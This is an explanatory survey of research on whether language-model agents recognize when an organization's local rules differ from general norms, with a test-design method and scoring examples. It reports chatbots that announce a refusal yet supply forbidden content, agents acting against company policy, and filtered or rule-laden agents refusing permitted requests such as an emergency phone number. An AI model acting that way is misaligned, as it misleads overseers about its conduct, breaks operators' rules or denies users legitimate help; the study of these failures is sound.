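# Whether language-model agents recognize when local rules depart from general norms

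## What it means to recognize a local rule

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. It reads files, fills in forms, sends messages and sometimes spends money on someone's behalf. The model learned how people usually do such things from the enormous quantity of text used in pretraining, the first stage of its training. But some organizations do things differently. A contract may give an ordinary word a special meaning, and a company may set approval limits that no outsider would guess. An agent that works in such places needs to be able to tell when its general knowledge may not apply.

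In an invented example, a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The usual convention is that one manager's approval is enough to release a payment, but this firm requires two signatures on every payment. An invoice for €900 arrives with one manager's approval, and a colleague tells the agent to pay it.

A model's *default norm* is the convention it applies when nobody has told it anything else, which here is to require one approval. The two-signature requirement is a *local rule*, meaning a rule, definition or convention that holds in one organization, document or community. The €900 invoice is a *departure*, a case in which the local rule requires something different from the default norm. An invoice that already carried two signatures would not be a departure, because the agent would pay it under either rule. An agent that handles only such invoices can work at the firm for weeks and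 make no mistakes without knowing that the local rule exists.

If the agent pays the €900 and reports that the job is done, it has made a *silent default*. If it instead opens the firm's payments policy or asks the finance manager how many signatures a payment needs, it has made a *check*. If it tells its colleague that it is assuming one approval is sufficient, it has raised a *flag*. A flag raised before the money leaves the account gives someone who knows the rule a chance to step in, though it doesn't uncover the rule itself.

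A *cue* is anything the agent can see, other than the rule itself, that suggests a local rule may depart from the default norm. Examples would be a payment form with a second, empty signature line, or a ledger in which every past payment has two names beside it. *Recognition* means treating the default norm as possibly wrong here. An agent shows recognition when it flags the issue, asks a question or looks something up. An agent that delays the payment because the bank's website is down has not shown recognition, even though it hasn't broken the firm's rule.

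### How far a convention reaches

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of a convention from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A convention is a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers, for example, say "hello" when they pick up the phone. Another word would work just as well, and people would switch to it if everyone around them did. Each convention also has a *scope*, the set of individuals who reproduce it. Disapproval of littering in parks has a wide scope, and the widest scope in a society is called *generic*. A rule in one author's childhood family that everyone washed their hands on coming home had a *narrow* scope.

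Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for behavior sustained by approval and disapproval of generic scope. The two-signature requirement would not qualify, which is one reason to call it a local rule. It may not even be a convention in Millikan's sense, if the firm adopted it after a fraud and keeps it for that reason. What matters for the agent is that the rule applies only within one firm, and whether it is also a convention makes little difference.

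Local rules often apply to only part of an organization. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical company that accepts price deviations below €250 from preferred suppliers but sends any deviation on medical equipment to compliance review. One subsidiary assigns its procurement specialists by plant, though one might expect it to assign them by product category. An agent that learned a rule in one department and applied it to the whole company could be wrong in the next department.

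The precedent-based definition also helps explain where default norms come from. Leibo and colleagues make it precise with a thought experiment that rewrites an actor's memories so that people in a given situation did something else. The more memories are rewritten, the more likely the actor is to do the other thing too. A language model's precedents come mostly from pretraining text about many organizations, and any single firm's habits make up almost none of that text. The model's default norm is therefore probably close to the convention of generic scope, and its knowledge of the local rule must come from another source.

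### Following, noticing, finding and remembering

To handle the €900 invoice and the next one correctly, an agent needs four abilities. It must follow the two-signature rule once told about it, notice without being told that one approval may not be enough, find the actual rule, and retain it for the next invoice. People often treat these as one ability, but a good score on one is weak evidence of the others.

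An agent can follow a local rule without noticing that it departs from the general norm. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave models 1,244 questions in which the prompt assigned a familiar word a new meaning. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, used the new meaning on 95.0% and 99.8% of them, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time. This shows how completely the default norm takes over when the rule is absent, though the 98% isn't an error rate, since nothing in the shortened prompt called for another reading. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *NormGym*, where an agent has to work out a hidden rule from the penalties a simulated community hands out. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 90.7%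 of episodes when it knew the rule and 44.0% when it had to infer it. Similarly, an agent at a hypothetical firm might hold every invoice that lacks the required signatures when the policy is in its instructions, and pay every one of them when it isn't.

An agent can also suspect that a local rule exists but fail to find it. For example, it might search the firm's shared drive for "invoice" and miss the approval rule because it is in a document called "Delegation of authority". In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured information in programming and database tasks and found both kinds of failure. Some agents held confident wrong beliefs and detected no gap, while others detected a great deal of uncertainty but still made errors.

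An agent can fail to find a local rule even when software searches for rules automatically, without the agent having to notice that it should look. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested a setup in which a program searched the company's documents before every request and passed the five most similar passages to the agent. An employee asked for notebooks and gave no cost center, the internal account that a purchase is charged to. The company required a cost center on every purchase request. The agent created the request anyway, because the rule was in a finance policy unrelated to notebooks and the search didn't return it. A search like this could also miss the two-signature rule, which applies to every payment and so doesn't resemble any particular one.

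An agent can learn a local rule, follow it, and later fail to remember it. On Monday it asks the finance manager, learns that a second signature is needed, and holds the invoice. On Tuesday it starts a new session with an empty context and pays the next invoice on one approval. A log of past work may not fix this, because an agent can store an experience without learning the rule behind it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Room* that a record of earlier interactions was not by itself enough for an agent to pick up a community's hidden rule. *Mem++* (2026), a paper on shared memory for agents in organizations, argues that conversational memory systems perform poorly on organizational questions because they leave out the reason for a decision, its conditions, and who approved it.

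The conditions matter most here, because an agent that stores a local rule without its scope will treat it as a new default norm. Suppose the agent writes down "payments need two signatures" and then works for a second client, who requires only one. It will hold up payments for no reason. Kirchdorfer and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave agents a store of extracted company rules. Most of the remaining errors were refusals of acceptable requests, which they traced to a rule that the extraction step had recorded too broadly.

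### Stated, reachable and absent rules

What an agent ought to do depends on where the rule is. A *stated* rule is already in the agent's context, for example in its instructions. A *reachable* rule is outside the context, but the agent would find it by checking. An *absent* rule can't be found by any check, perhaps because the firm never wrote it down and the only person who knew it no longer works there. Each situation can come with or without a cue.

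| Where the two-signature rule is | With a cue, such as a second signature line | Without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: the policy is in the agent's instructions | Hold the invoice and request the second signature | The same, though the agent has to connect the policy with this invoice unaided |
| Reachable: the policy is on the shared drive, or the finance manager can answer | Check before paying | Check if firms differ on rules of this kind and a mistake would be costly; otherwise act, with a flag |
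| Absent: no document contains it and nobody available knows it | Hold the payment if it can wait, and say why; if it can't wait, flag the assumption before acting | Act on the default norm, with a flag if firms differ on rules of this kind |

The table separates the cases more clearly than an agent can. Before it has tried a check, an agent usually can't tell a reachable rule from an absent one, so its first step should be the same in both cases. It can distinguish them only after a search finds nothing or a question goes unanswered. The agent may then wrongly conclude that no special rule exists, when it has learned only that it couldn't find one.

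A case can also move between columns during a task, since cues often appear only once the work is under way. An agent may have no cue, for example, until it opens the payment form. Trinh and colleagues tested this on database tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model asked about 61% of the gaps they had planted when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

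Some evidence on the bottom row comes from agents that Kirchdorfer and colleagues ran without access to company policy. In 30% of runs, the agents reached the outcome that the policy required, and they often created purchase requests that it forbade. This is better evidence of how badly default norms can fit a company's rules than of recognition, because the scoring covered only whether the agent created the right request or refrained, with no separate credit for raising a flag. The test was also small (ten scenarios, four runs of each) and used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

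### When nothing hints at an exception

No improvement in models will let an agent check only where a local rule departs from the general norm if nothing it can see distinguishes those cases. Suppose one firm accepts a single approval and another requires two signatures. Both send the agent the same €900 invoice with the same instruction, and the agent sees nothing else, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If its policy is to pay, it makes a silent default at the second firm. If its policy is to check, it catches the rule at the second firm but asks an unnecessary question at the first.

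Wu and Xiao encounter the same limit in contracts. One agreement in their collection uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, and a reader who sees only that clause can't tell that the term is so narrow.

But a careful reader could know that contracts very often define their capitalized terms. This is knowledge about a kind of rule, and it doesn't depend on any hint in the passage. Likewise, the agent at the firm can know that approval requirements differ from company to company, and look up this company's requirement for that reason alone.

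A hypothetical example shows how the two sorts of knowledge relate. Suppose 20 of every 100 firms require two signatures on all payments. Of those 20, 16 use a payment form with a second signature line, and so do 8 of the other 80. An agent that hasn't seen a firm's form should put the chance of a two-signature rule at 20%. If the form has a second line, the chance rises to 16 in 24, or two in three. If it has only one line, the chance falls to 4 in 76, or about 5%. The second line gives the agent reason to suspect a departure at this particular firm, but even before the agent sees the form, a 20% chance may be enough to warrant caution if the payment is irreversible.

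Whether it is enough depends on how much effort a check takes compared with the harm a wrong payment would do. An agent that remembers the answer needs to check only once per firm, which is a good reason to check on the first invoice instead of waiting for a suspicious one.

### Why the default is both useful and risky

An agent without default norms would be close to useless, because nobody can spell out every ordinary expectation in advance. Leibo and colleagues recall an old problem from AI safety research, in which a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. Researchers once expected to have to specify such common sense piece by piece, but a language model already has it, so a user can tell it to act as a human janitor would. Similarly, the invoice agent needs no instruction to avoid paying the same bill twice.

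The risk arises because writers, as Wu and Xiao point out, rely on the knowledge they believe their readers share. The drafter of a contract clause, for example, assumes the reader has seen the definitions. A language model shares largely general usage with that drafter. Pretraining can't easily supply the rest because, as Wynn and colleagues argue, community norms shift too quickly and differ too much between groups for a model's stored knowledge to keep up. At the two-signature firm, the longer staff have lived with the rule, the less reason they have to mention it. An agent may therefore find the fewest cues about the rules that insiders take most for granted.

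## How to design a test of recognition

A test of recognition has to show whether an agent suspects its default norm in the cases where that norm is wrong. Counting correct outcomes can't show this. An agent gets the right outcome automatically whenever the local rule and the default norm agree, and it sometimes gets there by luck when they don't. The tester needs to control what the local rule is and how much of it the agent can see, and also needs a record of what the agent did before it answered. The procedure has six steps:

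1. Give the agent the task with no rule in view and record what it does. This is its default norm.
2. Write a local rule that contradicts the default norm.
3. Add matched items, in which the local rule agrees with the default norm.
4. Run every item with the rule stated, with the rule reachable and with the rule absent.
5. Vary the cue.
6. Record checks and flags as well as answers.

### Choosing the cases

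To test whether an agent would notice the two-signature rule, a tester first gives the agent the €900 invoice with one manager's approval, without showing it the firm's rules, and repeats this 20 times in fresh sessions. If the agent pays 19 times, its default norm is that one approval is enough, and the two-signature rule contradicts it. If the agent pays about half the time, it has no settled default norm on this point, and the tester should drop the case. The tester should repeat this check for each model, because a rule that departs from one model's default norm may match another's.

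Running the tasks without the rule first lets a tester keep the items on which the rule makes a difference. *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,272 tasks that came with guidelines, such as a shopping site's rules for deciding whether two listings are the same product. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 86.48% correctly with the guidelines and 80.90% without them. It therefore didn't need the guidelines on most of the tasks, and a correct answer on those tasks is poor evidence that it can follow a rule against its own inclination. The guidelines raised its score by less than one percentage point for spotting made-up facts, about 10 points for matching products and about 14 for summaries.

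The local rule should be one that a real firm might have, and it should lead to a visibly different action. It should also be new to the model. If the tester borrowed a famous company's published expenses policy, the model might have seen it in pretraining and apply it without checking anything. A tester can create a new rule by keeping the case and changing the guideline. Diao and colleagues did this by having models rewrite rules to imitate the updates that businesses make. The same two products can then count as identical under one version of the guidelines and different under the next.

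Matched items are as important as departures, because without them a tester can't distinguish an agent that recognizes departures from one that queries every instruction. For the invoice, the best match is a second firm that sends the same invoice with the same instruction but requires only one approval. Wu and Xiao similarly built matches into their invented vocabularies by deciding, before generating any text, which common words would get a new meaning and which would keep the usual one.

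Matches also reveal the opposite mistake, in which an agent treats anything unusual in its context as the rule. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, call this *context-overfitting*, and call sticking to stored knowledge *context-ignoring*. They gave models a premise about cause and effect, then asked whether one event causes another. The premise could agree with what the model already knew, add to it, contradict it or be irrelevant to the question. An invoice test could use the same four versions, with a policy that requires one approval, adds a step the default norm doesn't mention, requires two signatures or concerns parking permits.

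A side experiment in the same paper shows that questions with an irrelevant premise can reveal when a model is relying on a shortcut. The researchers trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then trained them further on questions that began with a false premise. Early on, the models learned to repeat whatever the premise had named. This shortcut always gave the right answer to one kind of question, so it would have scored high on a test made only of such questions. The models never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant, even though the training set contained as many of those as of any other kind.

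### Running the items

Each item needs three runs, each in a fresh session so that the agent can't carry the rule over. In the stated run, the payments policy is in the agent's instructions. For the reachable run, the tester moves the policy to the shared drive, among other documents, and provides a simulated finance manager who answers questions. For the absent run, the tester deletes the policy and has the finance manager reply that she doesn't know. Nothing else should differ between the reachable and absent runs. If the agent has a search tool in only one of them, it can tell whether checking is likely to succeed before it tries.

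Next the tester varies the cue. The invoice might have no cue, a weak cue (the second signature line) or a strong cue (the ledger of double-signed payments). Some matched items need the cue too, because if the second signature line appeared only on departures, an agent could get a perfect score just by looking for it. Many firms also print that line and never use it. With 100 departures, 100 matched items, three runs and two levels of cue, the test takes 1,200 sessions before any repeats.

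The tester should decide in advance what counts as a check. Opening the payments policy counts, even if the agent then misreads it, but opening the invoice doesn't, because the invoice couldn't contain the firm's approval rule. The tester should also record whether the agent raised a flag before or after the payment.

An agent's words and actions can also disagree. *Compass* (Choi, Lee et al., 2026) tested chatbots on requests that their organizations had forbidden. Among the commercial models' failures on disguised versions of these requests, 61–65% were replies that announced a refusal and then gave the forbidden content. An agent might similarly write that a payment probably needs a second signature, then release it in the next step. A scorer who read only the message would credit the agent with caution.

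### The control run with the rule in view

If the agent pays the €900 in the reachable run, it may never have suspected that the firm had its own rule. But it might also have paid with the policy in front of it, in which case the payment doesn't show whether it recognized the rule. Only the stated run, where the agent is shown the policy, can separate these explanations. Li and colleagues included such a run in *NormGym*.

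The control is necessary because models don't always follow a rule they can see. The evidence closest to office work is in Compass. Choi and colleagues invented eight organizations, including a carmaker, a bank and a city government, and put each one's policies in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot. The carmaker's chatbot, for example, was told not to discuss other manufacturers, which a general-purpose chatbot does freely. When requests were plainly worded, seven models correctly handled 97.5–99.8% of the permitted ones but only 13–40% of the forbidden ones.

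These figures have some limitations. The researchers ran GPT-5, which scored lowest on forbidden requests, with minimal reasoning. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. A reply to a forbidden request passed only if it declined to give a substantive answer, so a chatbot that responded to a question about a rival by describing only its own company's cars could fail even though it had followed the policy. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points for every model is too large for strict scoring alone to explain.

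Conventions learned in the later stages of training can also be hard to override. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, has 1,012 instructions that contradict what models learn from training on example answers. One asks for advice on several points without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks, and others ask for deliberately wrong answers. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.66% and GPT-5 scored 73.72%, both at high reasoning effort. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54.22%, against 40.28% for the version that doesn't. These are 2025 models and the tasks are deliberately odd, but the results show that models sometimes follow a habit instead of a clear instruction, and that reasoning before answering probably helps.

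An ordinary sentence elsewhere in the prompt can also weaken a stated rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model to interpret one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 common words. In their example, "letter" means "mouse", and the model must complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. When the researchers added one sentence that used "mouse" normally, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, the model went back to preferring "mouse".

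This result concerns one small, older model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and measures the probability of the next word with no reasoning beforehand. The instruction was also about how to interpret a word, while the task was to produce one, so the model wasn't clearly disobeying. Still, an agent may follow a two-signature rule when it appears alone in a short prompt but fail to follow it among 30 pages of ordinary accounting text. In the control run, the tester should therefore state the rule within the same surrounding text that the agent will have in the other runs.

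Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 with reasoning and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and found that accuracy fell most when a premise contradicted the model's existing knowledge. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 90–100% of questions correctly when the premise agreed with their knowledge, 60–75% when it added something new, and about 50% when it contradicted their knowledge, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Llama showed a similar pattern. Some of the drop may come from the questions themselves. In one example, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and a sensible person could answer no when asked whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti.

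The oldest evidence comes from experiments with flipped labels. A researcher shows a model some film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise is labeled "negative", and asks it to label a new review. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that fully adopted the swap would score close to 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly adopted the swap. The GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, weakened the ability to follow the swap. Google's PaLM got as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version followed the swap no better than chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels restored the ability on some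 datasets.

All of those models are long obsolete, but small models still show the effect. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight film reviews with flipped labels, Gemma-3-4B still gave the ordinary label 81.6% of the time, while the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did so 37.4% of the time. Flipped labels are weaker evidence than Compass, though, because the prompt still asked for the review's sentiment and never mentioned a swap, so the model had to infer the local rule from the examples. Keeping to the ordinary labels may have been a reasonable interpretation of what the user wanted.

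An agent that gives a wrong answer in the stated run may have misapplied the local rule rather than followed the default norm. Diao and colleagues examined 15 mistakes that DeepSeek-R1, the best model on GuideBench, made on arithmetic with shopping coupons. They attributed 87% of them to faulty logic and only 13% to misunderstandings about everyday concepts. When they rewrote the rules by hand as mathematical expressions, the model's accuracy rose from 65.38% to 86.54%. The model was trying to follow the rules but had trouble applying them. A test of recognition should therefore use rules that are easy to apply, such as "two signatures on every payment."

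Some of the newest models almost always follow a simple stated rule, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a 2026 model, often didn't in Wu and Xiao's redefinition test. So the control is still necessary, and it takes little extra work because it reuses items the tester has already written. If an agent fails an item with the rule stated, its answer to that item in the reachable run shouldn't count for or against recognition. Its checks for the rule are still informative, because an agent can look up a rule and then fail to follow it.

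### A worked scoring example

In an invented result from the reachable run, the agent checks 30 of the 100 departures and gets 27 of those right. It silently applies the default norm to the other 70 and gets them all wrong. It checks only 12 of the 100 matched items but gets all 100 right, because the default norm is correct for them.

Recall is the share of departures that the agent checked, which is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Precision is the share of its checks that met a departure, which is 30 out of 42, or 71%. F1 combines the two in a single number that is low if either of them is low:

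$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.714 \times 0.30}{0.714 + 0.30} \approx 0.42$$

Trinh and colleagues use a score of this kind, which they call Ask-F1, for the questions that agents put to people.

The three departures that the agent checked and still got wrong need a separate explanation. If the agent also gets about 90% of departures right in the run where the rule is stated, it probably failed to follow the rule in these three cases. If it gets every departure right in that run, it probably looked in the wrong document or misread the answer it received.

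An even split between departures and matches is convenient for testing, but real work seldom looks like that. Suppose the test had 900 matched items instead of 100, and the agent behaved exactly as before. It would now check 108 of the matches, and its scores would look very different:

| | 100 departures, 100 matches | 100 departures, 900 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Departures checked | 30 | 30 |
| Matches checked | 12 | 108 |
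| Right answers | 127 of 200 | 927 of 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 63.5% | 92.7% |
| Recall | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 71% | 22% |
| F1 | 42% | 25% |

Overall accuracy has risen from mediocre to rather good, although the agent is no better at recognizing departures. An agent that never checked anything would score 90% on the larger test, only 10 points below a perfect agent. If departures were only 1% of the work, an agent with the habits in the table would have an overall accuracy of 99.3%, and only about one in 40 of its checks would find a departure. Task success therefore hides failures of recognition when departures are rare, as they probably are in most organizations.

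The Compass results can illustrate this with real refusal rates. If one request in 20 were forbidden, and all of them were plainly worded, GPT-5's scores would give it an overall accuracy of about 95%. Its operator might be satisfied with that figure without knowing that the chatbot lets through 87% of forbidden requests.

It is better to report the share of departures the agent checked (30%) and the share of matches it checked (12%), because neither depends on how common departures are in the test. Anyone who knows how common departures are in their own organization can calculate the other figures from these two. A tester should also include far more departures than normal work would contain. If departures make up 1% of tasks, a random sample would need about 10,000 tasks to yield 100 of them. Even with 100 departures, an observed recall of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from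 about 22% to 40%.

### How a test goes wrong

The wording or setup of an item can leak the answer. An instruction to "pay this invoice in line with company procedure" strongly hints that there is a procedure to find, as does a shared drive containing only a file called "Payments policy". Wu and Xiao screened their questions for one kind of leak, in which an answer option stood out because it shared words with a note about the term. Only 180 of 761 questions passed for all three kinds of note they used. With the source definition in view, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 91.1% of those 180 correctly, compared with 96.6% of the full set. Differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap, but leaks could easily have inflated the higher score.

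Testers can use the version without a cue to detect leaks. Without a cue, the agent should see exactly the same material in a departure as in its match, so it should check both equally often. If it checks 30% of the departures and 12% of the matches, something in the wording must be revealing which cases are departures. In the example above, the same difference is a good sign only if the tester's planted cues can account for it.

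Answer keys can be unsound, especially when a model writes them. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each of their four collections against the sources. Both models supported the key on 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies, 13 about contracts, 5 about a cryptocurrency exchange and 3 about Reddit communities. One of the researchers then answered 27 questions, most of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed, without seeing the keys. The researchers later judged 14 of the 27 invalid or poorly supported by the source. Test designers can detect an unsound key in the stated run, when several capable models have the rule in view and all give the same "wrong" answer. The best safeguard is to have someone who knows the rule answer each item before seeing the key.

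The scoring formula can be at fault too. Krishna Kumar's main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model, and he took this as proof that small models can't adopt flipped labels. But the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. His own figures for ordinary accuracy conflict with his conclusion, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label on 62.6% of the film reviews. A score of exactly 0% or 100% for every model should make a tester suspicious of the formula.

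An automated judge adds errors of its own. *Inverse IFEval* reports that its first judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time, and that choosing a judge for each type of instruction and improving its prompts raised agreement to 98%. When checks are rare, a 12% error rate can greatly inflate their count. In the larger version of the worked example, the agent makes 138 checks and leaves 862 items unchecked. A judge that wrongly saw a check in 12% of the unchecked items would add about 103 false checks.

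A tester who looks only at answers can mistake lucky guesses for recognition. Suppose the agent in the worked example had guessed at random on the 70 departures it didn't check, paying half of the invoices and holding the rest. It would have got about 35 of them right, for a total of 62 out of 100, but its recognition would have been no better. Lucky guesses are easiest to see in the absent run, where no check can find the rule. Any correct answers to departures in that run must come from guesses, leaks or a default norm less settled than the tester thought. Repeating each item also helps, because an agent that is guessing will change its answer. The recognition score should count only departures that the agent checked or flagged.

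Finally, an agent can score well on a test by asking about everything. On the smaller version of the worked example, an agent that checked all 200 items would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. It would beat the selective agent's F1 of 42% without recognizing anything. On the larger version, its precision would drop to 10% and its F1 to 18%, below the selective agent's 25%. The ranking of the two agents therefore depends on how many matched items the tester includes.

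Choi and colleagues saw this happen when they put a filter in front of each chatbot to block forbidden requests. With the filter, GPT-5's refusal rate on plainly worded forbidden requests rose from 13% to 97%, but its success on permitted requests that looked forbidden fell from 97% to 37%. In one such request, a user whose colleague had collapsed asked the health company's chatbot for the phone number of the emergency cardiac unit. GPT-5 still scored 95% on permitted requests that didn't look suspicious, so a test without the misleading ones would have made the filter look excellent. For the invoice agent, an equivalent test case is a payment form with a second signature line at a firm that requires only one approval.

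## What models do when the local rule is withheld

In the distribution contract mentioned earlier, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Suppose the distributor learns that another company is using a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. Under the ordinary meaning of "trademarks", the distributor probably has to report this to the manufacturer, but under the contract's definition it doesn't. When Wu and Xiao put this question to GPT-5.6-terra, it answered wrongly when given only the reporting clause and correctly when also given the definition. Their study covers many similar cases in which the local rule is missing.

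### The questions and the models

Wu and Xiao built four sets of questions. The first uses vocabularies they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some of the terms are common words with a new meaning, some are made-up words, and some are common words with their usual meaning, which serve as matched items. The second set comes from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts. The third comes from 35 Reddit communities with glossaries of their own jargon, such as "tank," which in many gaming communities means a player who takes hits to protect the group. The fourth comes from the documentation of a decentralized exchange, which lets people trade cryptocurrencies without a central operator. The Reddit and exchange questions are weaker evidence because their sources often allow more than one answer.

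Every question has four options and an answer key that a language model drafted from the source. The model under test answers once with only the passage and again with a definition. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 contract questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 questions about the invented vocabularies, and GPT-6-astra answered 456 of them.

The study's control used redefinition questions from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. A prompt might redefine π as 462 and then ask a question that depends on the new value. Crowd workers agreed with the answer key on every item they checked, but the larger models of the time tended to do worse than the smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models relied more on what they had learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

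The two OpenAI models no longer have trouble following new definitions, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the items. This trouble can explain few of the errors that its predecessor, V4 Flash, made on the invented vocabularies, because V4 Flash got only 2.9% of the 456 shared questions wrong when it had a short definition in view.

### Familiar words cause the most errors

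Without definitions, the two models made the following errors on the 456 questions:

| Class of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| All | 456 | 28.5% | 18.2% |

The usual-meaning row is a baseline that shows how hard the questions are when the default norm is right. Giving a common word a new meaning raised DeepSeek's error rate by 29 percentage points over that baseline and GPT-6-astra's by 32. GPT-6-astra made 6 errors to DeepSeek's 21 on words with their usual meaning and 20 to DeepSeek's 40 on invented words, but it still made 57 to DeepSeek's 69 on redefined words. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this result if general ability can't supply a meaning that exists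 only in a document the model hasn't seen.

A made-up word is safer than a familiar one partly because it has no usual meaning, so the model has to work from the passage. Its strangeness is also a cue that the word may have a local meaning. *X-SYNTH* (2026), a paper about software that learns a company's vocabulary from its employees' past activity, shows Claude Opus 4.6 processing an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". The model's reasoning marked both abbreviations as unknown and listed a document type, a system and a process step as possible meanings. At this company, FZ stands for "Formal Zone", and creating one means filing a new business opportunity. If the company had called the same record an "invoice", nothing in the email would have looked strange.

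Some research on models' internals fits this explanation. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal signals that track whether a model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. By changing these signals, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or make up facts about ones it didn't. A redefined word would presumably register as known because the model knows its usual meaning. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments tested named entities, not words with local meanings.

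Frequency probably matters too. In experiments reported in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), researchers trained models from scratch and varied how common one piece of knowledge was relative to a competing one. The rate of false statements rose steadily with the logarithm of that ratio. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) similarly found that when models name the wrong entity, they tend to name a more familiar one. A single company's meaning of "revenue" is far rarer in training data than the ordinary uses, if the model has seen it at all. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, lists "revenue", "active users" and "churn" (the loss of customers) among the terms that models misinterpret when they lack the organization's definitions, though none of these terms appears to need looking up.

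*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes treating such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user meant. In the contract example, the model in effect answered whether distributors should generally report trademark misuse. Its reasoning about that question may be sound, so a reviewer looking for a flaw in it may not find one.

### Whether a wrong answer gives any warning

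If models showed uncertainty when they answered wrongly, an agent could look up only the terms it was uncertain about. To test whether they do, Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash for ten more answers to each question, at a randomness setting that let the answers vary, and also asked how confident it was. They compared the wrong answers with the right ones.

Their measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a warning score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. A perfect warning score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5.

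| Class of word | Disagreement among ten answers | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented word | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 0.603 | 0.644 |
| All | 0.616 | 0.617 |

On redefined common words, the 95% intervals run from 0.49 to 0.62 for disagreement and from 0.38 to 0.55 for confidence, so neither signal is clearly better than chance. Stated confidence works best on invented words, as expected if a word's strangeness is a cue. An instruction to "look up any term you're unsure about" would therefore probably lead models to look up some of the invented words but few of the redefined ones.

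An error is *stable* if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. DeepSeek's first answer was wrong on 229 of the 761 questions, and on 93 of those (41%) all ten later answers repeated the same wrong option. The share was 44% for redefined words, 30% for invented words and 33% for words with their usual meaning. A majority vote among the ten answers left 142 of the 229 errors uncorrected.

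On another 61 of the 229 questions, the first answer was wrong but all ten later answers were right, which complicates these figures. The first answer was supposed to be the model's most probable option. If it was, any other option had a probability of at most one half, and the chance of drawing that option ten times in a row was at most 1 in 1,024. The two runs probably differed in something besides the randomness setting.

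The difference matters for majority voting, which corrected 87 errors. In 61 of those cases the ten answers were unanimous, so any one of them would have corrected the error without a vote. The difference may also make disagreement look like a worse signal of error than it is. On those 61 questions, the ten answers agreed with one another but contradicted the first answer, so comparing them with it would have revealed a problem. This comparison would still have missed the 93 stable errors.

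Stable errors also occur on general-knowledge questions, and they seem to persist as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open models on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer in larger models, but errors that stayed the same did not. Repeated sampling may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

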